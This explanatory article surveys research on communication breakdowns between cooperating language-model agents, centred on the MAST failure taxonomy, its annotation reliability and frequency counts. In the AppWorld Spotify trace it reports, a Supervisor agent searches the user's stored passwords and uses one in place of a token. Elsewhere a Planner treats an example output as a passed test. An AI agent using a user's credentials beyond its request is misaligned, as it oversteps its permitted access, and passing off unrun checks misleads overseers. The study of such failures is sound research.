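# Withheld information, ignored input and unasked clarifications between cooperating language-model agents

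## Four ways communication between agents breaks down

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that exchange messages to complete one task. Each agent is a language model with its own instructions and its own ability to act. Developers have built such systems to write software, solve mathematics problems and operate apps on a person's behalf. The systems often fail, and some of the failures have little to do with whether the models are good enough for the work. An agent may fail to pass on a fact that another needs, or ignore a message it has received. It may also act on an unclear instruction without asking what it means, or do something other than what it has just reasoned it should do.

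Since 2025, researchers have catalogued these breakdowns between large language model (LLM) agents by reading the records of failed runs and labelling what went wrong. Most later work refers to the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri, Pan and colleagues set out in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They started from the disappointing observation that teams of agents often did little better than a single agent on popular benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

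### Agents, messages and traces

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation. It keeps no record of earlier exchanges, so anything it should take into account must be in the text it receives, called the context. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program gives the model standing instructions ("you handle the phone app"), the history of the run so far, and a list of tools, which are functions the program can execute on request, such as a web search or a login. The model writes its reasoning and then an action. If the action is a tool call, the program executes it, adds the result to the history, and gives the longer text back to the model. The loop ends when the agent declares the task finished or the program reaches its step limit.

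In a multi-agent system, an agent can also send a message, which is text that the program copies into another agent's history. Many systems have an orchestrator, an agent that divides the task among the others and collects their results. In systems without one, the agents work in a fixed order or talk in a group chat where every agent receives every message.

Outside such a group chat, one agent cannot see what another has found out. Two agents may run on the same model and so share everything it learned in training, but they do not share what has happened in this run. Call their contexts *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. Apart from some randomness in how the model picks its words, agent B's next step depends only on *c*<sub>B</sub>. If agent A reads a manual, the manual enters *c*<sub>A</sub>, and nothing changes for B until text carrying the relevant fact enters *c*<sub>B</sub>. That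 text can come from a message from A, an orchestrator that forwards the fact, or a shared file that B opens. B's context also does not show what is missing from it. A human might notice that a colleague at the next desk has the manual open, but B has only its own text to go on.

Designers often want this separation because it keeps each agent's history short and limited to its own part of the job. But it also means that some agent has to decide, at every step, what is worth passing on.

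A trace records every message, stated reasoning step and action of every agent in one run. A reader can therefore see every agent's context and tell that the fact B lacked was in A's history the whole time. All the failure taxonomies in this field are based on reading traces this way.

### A login that kept failing

One of the traces in MAST comes from AppWorld, a test environment that simulates everyday apps such as a phone, email and a music player. Its tasks often require several apps. In the team that Cemri and colleagues examined, each app had its own agent, and these agents could share what they learned only through the orchestrator, called the Supervisor.

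In this run, the Supervisor needed contact information from the phone app. It told the Phone Agent to log in with an email address as the username. The Phone Agent read in the app's documentation that the username should be a phone number, but it used the email address anyway. The login failed. The Phone Agent did not tell the Supervisor which username format the app required, and the Supervisor did not ask. After several more fruitless exchanges like this, the Supervisor marked the task as failed.

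Either model was capable of resolving this with one sentence. The Phone Agent could have said that the app required a phone number, or the Supervisor could have asked what format the username needed. The Supervisor's context held its own instruction and a report that the login had not worked. A wrong password or a locked account could explain that report as well as a wrong username could, so the Supervisor could not tell which had happened. But it had seen repeated errors, which are a sign that some information is missing.

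### The four definitions

Cemri and colleagues distinguish 14 ways of failing, which they call failure modes, and sort them into three categories.

| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design issues | 1.1 departing from the task's requirements; 1.2 stepping outside the assigned role; 1.3 repeating steps already done; 1.4 losing earlier parts of the conversation; 1.5 not recognising when to stop |
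| Inter-agent misalignment | 2.1 restarting the conversation; 2.2 not asking for clarification; 2.3 drifting off the task; 2.4 withholding information; 2.5 ignoring another agent's input; 2.6 acting against one's own reasoning |
| Task verification | 3.1 stopping too early; 3.2 checking the result only in part or not at all; 3.3 checking it wrongly |

The four communication breakdowns are modes 2.2, 2.4, 2.5 and 2.6. The same category includes conversation reset, where a dialogue restarts without good reason and may lose progress, and task derailment, where the agents drift from the objective.

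Information withholding (2.4) occurs when an agent has important data or insights that could affect other agents' decisions but does not share them. The standard example is the Phone Agent's silence about the username format. The definition does not require intent, though the word "withholding" suggests it. It covers both an agent that does not realize a teammate needs a fact and one that considers the fact and leaves it out.

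The Supervisor's half of the episode falls under mode 2.2, fail to ask for clarification. Cemri and colleagues define this as an inability to request additional information when the data are unclear or incomplete, which may lead to wrong actions. "Inability" is a slightly odd word here, since the Supervisor was in constant exchange with the agent that had the answer. "Unasked clarification" is a better description, because a reader of the trace can see only that an agent had an open question, could have asked someone, and proceeded without asking.

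Suppose instead that the Phone Agent had reported the required format and the Supervisor had again told it to log in by email. This would be ignored input (2.5), in which an agent disregards other agents' input or recommendations, or fails to consider them adequately. Whoever applies the label has to judge what counts as adequate. From the outside, an agent that weighs a teammate's advice and rejects it for a good reason can look much like one that never read it.

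Reasoning-action mismatch (2.6) is a discrepancy between an agent's reasoning and the action it takes. The Phone Agent's conduct also comes close to this. If an agent writes in its reasoning that the app needs a phone number and then submits an email address in its next tool call, it contradicts itself within a single step. This failure is less closely tied to communication because it occurs inside one agent. It still matters to the team, because when agents keep separate histories, teammates usually receive the action or its result but not the reasoning that contradicted it.

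So a single short episode can carry two labels, arguably three, which is normal. In the data that Cemri and colleagues released, each trace has 14 entries, one per failure mode, set to 1 if the mode occurs and 0 if it does not. One run of ChatDev, a system in which agents play the roles of a small software company, has a 1 for all four of the breakdowns just defined and for task derailment. Another ChatDev run on the same set of programming tasks has a 1 for the missing question and for derailment, and a 0 for the other three breakdowns. Each label applies to the whole run and does not record how many times the failure happened, at which step, or whether the run would have succeeded without it.

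### How Cemri and colleagues built MAST

The taxonomy came from traces of five systems. Six annotators read more than 150 traces, which averaged over 15,000 lines each. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate a software company, HyperAgent is a team for software engineering, AG2 is a general framework for agents that converse (here, about mathematics problems), and the fifth system was the AppWorld team. The annotators started without preset categories. They noted whatever went wrong, compared the notes across traces, and grouped those that seemed to describe the same thing. Social scientists call this approach grounded theory and use it when nobody yet knows the right categories.

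*Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, a workshop paper by Pan, Cemri and colleagues (2025), gave an early version of the list, with 18 failure modes in four categories, based on four annotators' work on five systems. "Organizational breakdowns" was then a separate category from conflict and coordination gaps between agents. The later version has 14 modes in three categories.

What drove the revisions was a test of whether different people, working alone, would put the same labels on the same trace. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects raw agreement for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

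κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of labels on which two annotators agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected if each assigned labels at random, at their usual rates. Correcting for chance matters a great deal for failure labels because most modes are absent from most traces, so two careless annotators who nearly always answer "no" will nearly always agree. If the observed agreement is 90 percent and chance would give 80 percent, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.5.

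In the first round, kappa was 0.24, and annotators who had read the same definitions mostly saw different failures. They discussed their disagreements, rewrote definitions, and merged or dropped modes that they could not tell apart. On fresh traces, they then reached 0.92 in the second round and 0.84 in the third. The published paper reports agreement between annotators of 0.88, which equals the mean of the second and third rounds.

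The 0.88 agreement score is good evidence that people who have discussed the final definitions can apply them consistently. It is weaker evidence that a newcomer with only the written definitions would apply them the same way. The sample is also small, with 19 traces and three annotators in the released file of human labels. The list of modes changed during testing, from 18 to 17 and finally 14, so a code in an early round does not always stand for the same failure as that code in a later one.

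Reading traces this long by hand does not scale to the full dataset, so Cemri and colleagues built an LLM annotator. This language model receives a trace with the definitions and examples of the 14 modes, and marks whether each mode occurs. After finding high but not perfect agreement with human labels, they ran it on 1,642 traces from seven systems. The two systems added were Magentic-One and OpenManus, both general-purpose assistants. The tasks came from eight benchmarks and ranged from school mathematics to repairing real software. The frequencies that later papers quote from MAST therefore come almost entirely from the LLM annotator, as do the 1s and 0s in the ChatDev examples above.

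The models inside these systems were GPT-4o and its smaller sibling GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a Qwen2.5 model and CodeLlama. All of them are now old. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and CodeLlama dates from 2023. A trace from such a model is good evidence that a kind of failure exists and of what it looks like, and much poorer evidence of how often a current model commits it. (The researchers also tried two repairs, better role descriptions and a different orchestration, and concluded that the failures needed more involved solutions.)

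In October 2026, *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied MAST's original annotator prompt and all 14 definitions unchanged, replacing only the model behind the annotator with the newer GPT-5 mini. Other work from the same month departs from MAST, partly because it studies different kinds of systems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST comes from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. Where each agent holds its own context and works for a different person or organisation, conversation reset and step repetition do not arise in the same way, since there is no common process to reset. Failing to ask for clarification becomes a more acute problem there. Ignored input also has a close counterpart, in which an agent delegates work to another and then does not integrate the result.

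*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also words its categories differently from MAST. Its category for poor information sharing covers relevant information that one agent holds and does not communicate clearly to others. This would include a garbled message, whereas MAST's definition covers only a failure to share. The nearest category to ignored input covers agents that accept weak reasoning without scrutiny, which is almost the reverse of disregarding a teammate. Instead of unasked clarifications, the paper lists a mismatch of interpretation, in which two agents work from different readings of the task. An unasked question may well let such a mismatch persist, but the category describes the mismatch itself.

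## How to tell one breakdown from another

Suppose an orchestrator sends one agent to look for the cause of a bug that another agent has already found. The decision didn't take that finding into account, but the decision alone doesn't show why. The agent that had the finding may never have sent it, the orchestrator may have received it and ignored it, or the program that runs the agents may have cut the message from the orchestrator's history to save space. Cemri and colleagues point out that withholding, ignored input and lost history can all look alike. They need different repairs, though. For example, telling the sender to report more doesn't help a receiver that already had the message.

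### Five questions to ask of a trace

A reader with a trace can follow the missing fact from where it entered the system to the decision made without it. Asking the following five questions in order shows where the fact was lost.

| Question | What the answer points to |
|---|---|
| Did any agent hold the fact? | If none did, the team never found it. This is a failure of search or reading, and no message could have repaired it. |
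| Did that agent send it? | If not, information withholding, unless something other than the agent removed the fact on the way. |
| Was it still in the receiver's context at the moment of decision? | If not, loss of conversation history (mode 1.4 in MAST). |
| Did the receiver use it? | If not, ignored input. If the receiver's reasoning used the fact and its action went against that reasoning, reasoning-action mismatch. |
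| Would a question have obtained it? | If the receiver lacked the fact, had some sign of the gap and could have asked an agent that held it, unasked clarification. |

The question about asking can add a second label to one already assigned, as it does for the failed AppWorld login.

Another failure taxonomy, *Diagnosing with Insights* (September 2026), has separate categories for essential information that is missing from the model's input and for relevant information in the history that the agent overlooks. But the category for missing information would cover both a fact that nobody found and a fact that a teammate withheld.

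*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* uses a single category for evidence that agents ignored, left out of the debate or did not share with the agents who needed it. That category applied to 300 traces, and the count does not show how many were the sender's failure and how many the receiver's. The paper has separate categories for failing to retrieve evidence or connect it to the right question, which applied to 715 traces, and for misreading evidence, which applied to 14.

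Message logs can be used to distinguish some breakdowns without a reader's judgement. *Silo-Bench* (2026), a test environment for agents that must combine distributed data, applies fixed rules to the logs. An agent submits prematurely if it answers before reaching the minimum number of peers that the task requires. It makes a computation error if the log confirms that it received all the data and its answer is still wrong. Premature submission was the most common failure, at 37.2 percent. In one 100-agent task, an agent answered after contacting only 28 of the 100. It could have asked for the missing data, so this failure resembles an unasked clarification.

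Controlled comparisons can also separate the causes at the level of a whole system. *TeamGym* (2026) tests the same model on the same problem under three conditions: a single agent gets all the pivotal information, a team gets the same information split among its members, or the members must first find their pieces in longer source material. The fall in success from the single agent to the team is the communication gap, and the further fall when the team has to search is the retrieval gap. Both gaps were substantial in all four domains tested, though their size varied with the domain and the model. These comparisons give cleaner evidence than labels, but they cannot explain any particular run, and the communication gap combines failures to send information with failures to integrate what arrived.

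### Three traces from MAST

Two of the traces come from HyperAgent, the software-engineering team. *HyperAgent* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a central Planner that does the harder reasoning and delegates to three other agents. The Navigator searches the code, the Editor changes it, and the Executor runs tests.

In the trace known as matplotlib-25433, the team had to repair a bug in matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. While searching, the Navigator wrote down a possible fix, changing one function to redraw the figure and unblock input to the on-screen controls. Its message to the Planner contained the code of two relevant classes but not the fix. Under the five questions, this is withholding, because the Navigator had an idea that could have affected the Planner's decision and did not pass it on. Cemri and colleagues also label it withholding, and they add a label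 for stepping outside the assigned role because the Navigator came up with a fix when nobody had asked it for solutions. An agent that kept strictly to its role would have sent much the same message.

In the same trace, the Executor also reported that the output it had shown was just an example, yet the Planner thanked it for running the test and took the test as passed. This fits ignored input fairly well, because the Planner received the fact and then disregarded it, but the published entry for this trace lists only the role violation and the withholding.

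In pylint-6506, the team was working on pylint, a tool that checks Python code for errors. When pylint was given an option it did not recognise, it printed a long technical error report instead of a short message. The Navigator found the function responsible, worked out that pylint should catch the error and print a friendlier message, and wrote the code for this under the heading "Final Answer". The message that reached the Planner named the file and the function and included some abbreviated code, but left out the fix. The Planner replied that the next step was to investigate how to change the error handling, which the Navigator had already done.

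Cemri and colleagues label this trace a reasoning-action mismatch, because the Navigator reached one conclusion and told the Planner something else. The trace fits withholding just as well and closely resembles the matplotlib trace. There is a reasonable case for the labels, though it relies on a distinction the definitions do not make. The pylint Navigator had presented the fix as its answer, so sending anything else contradicted its reasoning, whereas the matplotlib Navigator had only raised a possibility.

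It is also possible that neither label is right, because a summarizer may have dropped the fix before it reached the Planner. In the design that Phan and colleagues describe, the Planner does not read the other agents' logs directly. It receives summaries written by a small, separate language model, which was Llama 3.1 8B in their experiments. Cemri and colleagues do not say whether their runs used a summarizer, but the pylint message looks like the work of one. It has placeholder comments in place of the body of the code. It also contains the remark that a certain method is "not shown in the provided code snippet", which is an odd thing for the Navigator to write, as it had tools for opening the file. If a summarizer dropped the fix, the Navigator did not withhold anything or act against its reasoning, and new instructions for the Navigator would not help. Phan and colleagues acknowledge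 in their error analysis that communication between agents can lose details about execution results and code locations.

The remaining trace comes from the AppWorld team. A user wanted every song in their Spotify playlists rated five stars. The Spotify Agent asked the Supervisor for an access token, a temporary code that an app issues after a login. The Supervisor did not have one, so it searched the user's stored account passwords for the token and used the password instead. The label is failure to ask for clarification.

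The test's result here depends on which fact the reader takes to be missing. If it is how to obtain a token, the Spotify Agent could have supplied it, since each app's agent had detailed instructions and documentation for its own app. A one-line question from the Supervisor would have obtained it. This reading agrees with the published label, and it also makes the Spotify Agent's bare request for a token a case of withholding. If the missing fact is that the Supervisor had a password and no token, the Spotify Agent lacked it and could have asked for the login details. Cemri and colleagues had instructed the app agents to seek clarification from the Supervisor whenever necessary, but they describe no matching instruction for the Supervisor.

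The Supervisor also probably had no sign that information was missing. It seems to have assumed that the token would be among the passwords, so it would have had no reason to ask.

### Sufficiency, selection and utilization

Reading traces after the fact leaves these ambiguities open because nobody controlled what the agents could have sent. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) varied the messages on tasks for which they could calculate the best possible answer from any given set of facts. They distinguish three requirements. Sufficiency means that the form of the message can carry the information the decision needs. Selection means that the sender picks out and sends the relevant evidence. Utilization means that the recipient correctly uses what it receives. Selection and utilization match the questions about sending and using. Sufficiency covers a case that the five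 questions miss, in which every agent reports honestly and accurately but the fact still does not get through.

In their example, one agent knows which type of connector a customer ordered and another knows which type was delivered. The order and the delivery are each equally likely to be type A or type B, independently of each other. The question is whether the delivery matches the order.

Suppose the agents exchange their estimates of the probability of a match. The first agent sees that the customer ordered type A. The delivered connector is type A with probability 1/2, so the agent's honest estimate is 50 percent. It would also be 50 percent if the customer had ordered type B. The same goes for the second agent. Both agents therefore report 50 percent in all four possible situations, and someone who reads the reports learns nothing.

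Chu and Shen measure the damage by logarithmic loss. A forecast that gives probability *p* to what actually happens costs −log *p*, so a confident wrong forecast costs a great deal. With only the two reports to go on, the best available forecast is 1/2, and it costs −log(1/2) = log 2 ≈ 0.693 every time. With the two connector types in hand, the forecast is 0 or 1 and always right, so it costs nothing. The reporting loss is the difference:

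Δ = *R*(reports) − *R*(facts) = log 2 − 0 = log 2

Here *R* is the lowest expected loss that anyone could achieve with the information in brackets. It is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits, and log 2 nats is exactly one bit, the whole answer to a yes-or-no question. The agents could not recover that bit by being more honest or better at estimating.

The probabilities that agents report are sometimes enough to recover the exact answer. In Chu and Shen's monitoring task, three agents each have a private sensor reading that is right 70 percent of the time, and all of them see one shared inspection of a machine that may be faulty. The readings are independent given the machine's true state, so the reports can be combined exactly if the shared evidence is counted only once. Suppose a fault is as likely as not beforehand, the inspection is right 75 percent of the time,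 and the inspection and all three sensors indicate a fault. The inspection alone makes the odds of a fault 3 to 1. An agent's own sensor reading multiplies them by 0.7/0.3, so each agent reports odds of 7 to 1. Multiplying the three reports gives 343 to 1, which counts the inspection three times. Dividing by 3 twice corrects this and gives about 38 to 1, the odds that an agent with all the readings would have calculated. This corrected pooling recovered the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings with both main models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B.

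Corrected pooling broke down on a fuller version of the connector task, in which the product also had to meet the order's requirements for capacity and temperature. It got 44 of 60 cases right, compared with 60 of 60 when a fixed rule forwarded the underlying specifications to a language model that made the final decision. Both Qwen models had reported their own probabilities exactly, so the shortfall came from the format. Corrected pooling's 73 percent was also little better than the 72 percent an agent would get by always answering "incompatible", since only 18 of the 64 possible combinations of order and product are compatible.

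Chu and Shen then checked whether the calculated loss predicts the observed loss. They built nine variants of a sensor task with different amounts of built-in loss and compared pooling with a reader that had all the facts. The 27B model's measured penalty was within 0.020 nats of the prediction in every variant. The 9B model's penalty was further from the prediction because the model also made errors in estimating probabilities and in reading the full evidence.

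The experiment on selection used a lookup task. One agent has a manual with 16 or 64 entries, each stating whether a particular error code means the machine needs service. The other agent knows which code has come up. If the agent with the manual has to speak first, it cannot know which entry matters, so in theory a reliable message must grow in proportion to the length of the manual. If the other agent speaks first, a 64-entry manual needs only six bits for the code and one for the reply.

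With messages limited to 64 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), a fixed rule that sent as many entries as would fit led to 74 correct answers out of 100. Seven entries fitted, and the right one was among them in only 29 cases. In the rest, the reader had to guess. Asking first led to 100 correct answers out of 100 for both Qwen models. When everyone could see the code from the start, both methods scored 100, so the advantage of asking first came from the question being private.

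When language models chose the entries themselves, they did slightly worse than the fixed rule, with 66 correct for the 9B model and 69 for the 27B. They sent an average of 2.8 and 4.9 entries respectively, fewer than would have fitted. No sender could have known which entry to include, although sending fewer than would fit might still be labeled withholding.

Asking first is not always necessary. Chu and Shen also compressed the manual into hexadecimal digits, so that all 64 entries and the error code fitted within the limit. One message then did as well as a question and a reply, with 50 of 50 correct for each. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens had the same effect with the uncompressed manual. Whether failing to ask was a mistake therefore depends on what the other agent could have sent unprompted, and how many tokens that would have taken.

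To isolate utilization, they extended the manual to 1,024 entries. The complete encoded table now fitted in a 256-token message, and it reached the 27B reader in every case. With 4,096 tokens for reasoning, the reader still got only 22 of 25 right. With the same prompts and 32,768 reasoning tokens, it got 25 of 25. The sample is small, but the comparison is clean because only the reasoning budget changed. Someone who had only the original traces would see a fact present in the context and absent from the answer, and might well label the failure ignored input, when it was closer to running out of reasoning tokens.

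In one version of the delivery task from the message audits, the agents took turns selecting facts, and the 9B and 27B models got 50 and 53 of 60 cases right. Every error occurred when a specification was missing, and the same model answered each of those cases correctly when it had all the facts. The cause was how the protocol divided the 64 tokens. It advised the first speaker to send at most two facts, although three were relevant and would have fit. The first speaker was following this advice, even though the omission looks like withholding.

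The other audit concerns Gemma-4-E4B, a small model from a different family. It was supposed to send the error code first, but in 32 of 50 exchanges the code never arrived, nearly always because the agent sent an empty message. Asking first therefore gave Gemma no advantage over the fixed rule (35 correct against 37). The reader answered correctly in all 16 cases where it received both the code and the right entry. The 9B model occasionally made the same omission, and the readers then usually guessed with complete confidence. In 17 of the 18 wrong answers that followed a missing code, the reader gave a probability of 0 or 1, so its forecast did not show that anything was missing.

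The tasks were synthetic and the models small, and a relay copied the selected facts word for word, so the garbling that happens in free conversation could not occur. The method carries over best. Chu and Shen checked which facts reached the reader and, as a control, gave the same model all the evidence. If the model still fails with all the evidence, communication is not the problem.

### One label, many origins

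Ordinary failed runs come without such a control, and their labels give little indication of where the trouble began. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection in which people had marked the decisive step in each failure, and seven came from the MAST data. A language model read each full trace and located the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. It classified the fault by the phase of work in which it arose, such as planning or checking, and by the part of the system's state it first corrupted, such as an agent's beliefs about the task or the messages between agents. It also assigned MAST labels to each run.

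Each of the ten labels that occurred in at least five runs had between 4 and 11 different origins. Reasoning-action mismatch appeared in 43 runs and had ten origins. In 18 of those runs the original fault was a wrong decision made with adequate information, and in 15 it was a fabrication, where an agent asserted something it had never observed. Failure to ask for clarification appeared in 12 runs and had five origins. In half of those runs the trouble started before any work was done, when a managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task. The team could have asked about it, but the handover is the first thing to fix.

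The range of 4 to 11 makes the labels look somewhat less informative than they are. A label that appears in more runs has more chances to collect origins, and the origins cluster, with three of the ten accounting for 30 of the 43 reasoning-action mismatches. The annotation was also done by a language model, with no human check of its agreement. The closest substitute is a comparison with the decisive steps that humans marked in Who&When. The model placed the origin on the same step in 40 of 88 runs, earlier in 37 and later in 11. The earlier placements are what one would expect if people tend to mark the step where a bad assumption did its damage rather than the step where it entered.

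Wang and colleagues also found that in 68 of the 95 runs, something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on unchanged. In these 60 runs, the receiver did not use the fact. Only some of them would count as ignored input in MAST's sense, because the evidence was sometimes a tool's output and not a teammate's message. Withholding and ignored input themselves each appeared in fewer than five runs, too few for Wang and colleagues to report their origins.

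## How often each breakdown is recorded, and how far the counts can be trusted

A label can be useful for counting how often a failure happens even if it gives little indication of where the failure began. The most quoted counts come from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, and they differ between its April and October 2025 versions. The April figures cover a little over 200 traces. By October, Cemri and colleagues had extended the collection to 1,642.

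| Breakdown | Share of all failure labels, April 2025 | Share of all failure labels, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to ask for clarification (2.2) | 11.65% | 6.80% |
| Information withholding (2.4) | 1.66% | 0.85% |
| Ignored input (2.5) | 0.17% | 1.90% |
| Reasoning-action mismatch (2.6) | 13.98% | 13.2% |

Reasoning-action mismatch is the most common of the four breakdowns in both the April and October versions, and failure to ask for clarification is second. Withholding and ignored input are rare in both, though the rarer of the two differs between versions. Together the four make up 27 percent of the labels in April and 23 percent in October.

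These percentages are shares of all failure labels, not of runs. In each version, the figures for the 14 failure modes add up to 100 percent, so the October figure of 0.85 percent means that withholding accounted for eight or nine of every 1,000 failure labels.

A mode's share can also fall because other modes have become more common, so the drop in failure to ask, from 11.65 to 6.80 percent, is poor evidence that agents had started asking more questions. The two versions also cover different mixtures of systems, tasks and models, and nobody reran the April systems to see what had changed. It seems safest to treat the versions as two separate samples. Weak open models probably account for part of the elevenfold rise in ignored input, since they ignored their teammates far more often than the stronger models did.

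### From labels to runs

In MAST's data, each mode is either present or absent in a run, so a run contributes at most one label per mode. This makes the conversion simple:

share of runs with a mode = the mode's share of labels × average number of labels per run

The average number of labels per run varies a great deal. Cemri and colleagues give full counts for 400 runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT, the two simulated software companies, on two open models. The models were Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters and the much weaker CodeLlama with 7 billion. The counts total 1,887 labels, or 4.7 per run.

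| Breakdown | Qwen2.5-Coder, 200 runs | CodeLlama, 200 runs | All 400 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to ask for clarification | 5 | 31 | 36 (9%) |
| Information withholding | 0 | 2 | 2 (0.5%) |
| Ignored input | 14 | 82 | 96 (24%) |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | 36 | 111 | 147 (37%) |

Mismatch accounts for 7.8 percent of the labels in this set but occurs in more than a third of the runs. Ignored input, which looks negligible in the April figures, occurs in almost a quarter of them.

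CodeLlama, the weaker model, accounts for 82 of the 96 runs with ignored input and 31 of the 36 with a missing question. The counts also depend on the system's design. With CodeLlama, mismatch appeared in 93 of 100 ChatDev runs but only 18 of 100 MetaGPT runs. A single percentage for "multi-agent systems" averages over these differences.

Other systems produce fewer labels per run. AG2 with GPT-4o averaged 2.2 labels on school mathematics and 3.1 on olympiad problems. The accompanying text describes school mathematics as having far fewer inter-agent failures than the other tasks, but the published rates of these failures are highest there, at 1.33 per run, so either the text or the rates must be wrong. A smaller set of 60 ChatDev and MetaGPT runs averaged 1.2 labels.

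If the whole collection averages between 1.2 and 4.7 labels per run, the October shares would put mismatch in roughly 16 to 62 percent of runs, failure to ask in 8 to 32 percent, ignored input in 2 to 9 percent, and withholding in 1 to 4 percent. These ranges are too wide to be much use as estimates, but they show that a failure's share of labels is a poor guide to how often a user would meet it.

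Wang and colleagues labelled failed runs with MAST's modes and found a similar ranking. Reasoning-action mismatch and failure to ask for clarification were much more common than withheld information and ignored input.

### Testing the annotator

An LLM annotator, OpenAI's 2024 model o1, produced MAST's counts. Cemri and colleagues compared its labels with human ones. When given worked examples of each failure mode, o1 found 77 percent of the failures people had marked (recall 0.77), and people agreed with 83 percent of the failures it marked (precision 0.83). Without the examples, recall was 0.62 and precision 0.68.

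For this test, they used the human labels from the third round of their agreement study, which covered five traces. The scores themselves suggest a test of about that size. The smallest whole numbers that reproduce the recall and precision are 13 failures marked by people and 12 by the annotator, with 10 in common. That makes five errors. An accuracy of 0.94, which they also report, then implies about 85 yes-or-no judgements. Chance agreement on 85 such judgements would be 0.749, which gives

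κ = (0.941 − 0.749) / (1 − 0.749) ≈ 0.77

and 0.77 is the kappa they report. Five traces checked against an intermediate list of 17 modes would give exactly 85 judgements, and six traces checked against the final 14 would give 84, which fits equally well. This is a reconstruction, and larger tests with the same proportions would produce the same scores. But it agrees with the description of the test, and the accuracy is less impressive in this light. An annotator that answered "no" every time would have been right on 72 of the 85 judgements, or 85 percent.

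The test included only 13 failures across 14 or more modes, an average of less than one per mode. If withholding makes up about 1 percent of failures, we would expect about 0.1 cases in the test, so it most likely included none. The recall of 0.77 therefore measures how well the annotator finds common failures. Even for those it is imprecise, since finding 10 of 13 is compatible with a true recall of about 46 to 95 percent.

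The annotator's false alarms do not show that the withholding counts are mostly noise, though. In the reconstruction, it raised two false alarms in 72 chances, a rate of 2.8 percent. At that rate, it would have wrongly marked about 11 of the 400 open-model runs for withholding. It marked only two in total, so its false-alarm rate for withholding must be much lower than its average across labels.

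The more serious worry is that the annotator missed cases, which the low count cannot rule out. If both of its labels were correct but it missed four of every five real cases, the true number would be about 10 runs in 400, or 2.5 percent. Withholding would still be unusual in these systems, but five times as common as recorded.

Mislabeling can distort the count of a rare mode even when the overall error rate is low. The pylint trace, which carries the mismatch label, fits withholding just as well. If one in twenty of the October mismatch labels belonged under withholding, withholding's share would rise from 0.85 to about 1.5 percent, while mismatch's share would hardly change. Cemri and colleagues found that some pairs of modes with similar symptoms tend to appear in the same traces, with correlations of up to 0.63, and they warn that an automated annotator might conflate different root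 causes.

### Does withholding mark a failed run?

Cemri and colleagues also compared successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT, without telling the annotator the outcomes. Withholding occurred in 5.0 percent of ChatDev's failed runs and 5.6 percent of MetaGPT's, and in none of the successful runs. They conclude that it appears almost exclusively in failed runs and describe it as one of the critical bugs that are highly likely to derail a task.

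Cemri and colleagues give only percentages, but the number of runs can be inferred from them. Every figure for ChatDev's successes is a multiple of 10 percent and every figure for its failures is a multiple of 5 percent, which suggests 10 successful runs and 20 failed ones. The MetaGPT figures fit 12 successes and 18 failures. Each system would then have 30 runs, which is the number of tasks in ProgramDev, the benchmark that Cemri and colleagues wrote for the two systems. Ten successes in 30 also matches the 33.33 percent success rate they report for ChatDev on that benchmark.

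So the claim rests on one failed run in each system. In total, withholding appeared in 2 of 38 failed runs and 0 of 22 successful ones. If it had no connection with the outcome at all, the chance that both cases would fall among the failures is

(38/60) × (37/59) ≈ 0.40

A result that would occur 40 percent of the time by chance is very weak evidence. Withholding is plausibly harmful, since the failed AppWorld login shows how one missing fact can make a task fail, but the comparison adds little to that example.

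The same runs give no clear result for the other three breakdowns. Failure to ask appeared in 2 of the 22 successful runs and 2 of the 38 failed ones, so it was slightly more common among the successes. Mismatch appeared in 2 of the successes and 6 of the failures. Ignored input did not appear in these runs, but it appeared 96 times in the 400 open-model runs.

### Counts from failed debates

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* provides a much larger set of labels, from a different kind of system. Pitre and colleagues had teams of three, five or seven agents debate questions from eight datasets covering finance, medicine, ethics, general knowledge, multi-step research and programming. The agents ran on open models ranging from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B. Of the 7,300 debates, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the researchers analysed the 3,211 of these that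 lasted more than one round.

The researchers began with six broad categories, including communication, consensus and tool use, and drew the finer labels from the debate traces. A small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, summarized each debate on a card describing what went wrong, with evidence, and proposed short tags for the failures. The researchers merged near-duplicate tags and assigned the rest to the broad categories. They grouped tags that fit no category by similarity of meaning, and another model judged whether each group needed its own label. They also cleaned up the labels by hand. A debate can have several labels.

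Three of the resulting labels come close to breakdowns between agents, and all three are uncommon.

| Label | Failed debates, of 3,211 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Poor information sharing | 29 | 0.9% |
| Interpretation mismatch between agents | 98 | 3.1% |
| Ignored or weakly challenged evidence or reasoning | 156 | 4.9% |

These are shares of runs, so they are not directly comparable with MAST's shares of labels. The definitions also differ, and Pitre and colleagues count ignored corrections separately, under a much larger category for failures to recover from errors.

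The figure for poor information sharing is low because the agents had little opportunity to withhold anything. In the basic version of the debates, every agent received the same question and no other material, so none had private facts to keep back. From the second round on, the program showed each agent the others' previous answers, confidence scores and reasoning, so the agents did not have to decide whether to share their arguments.

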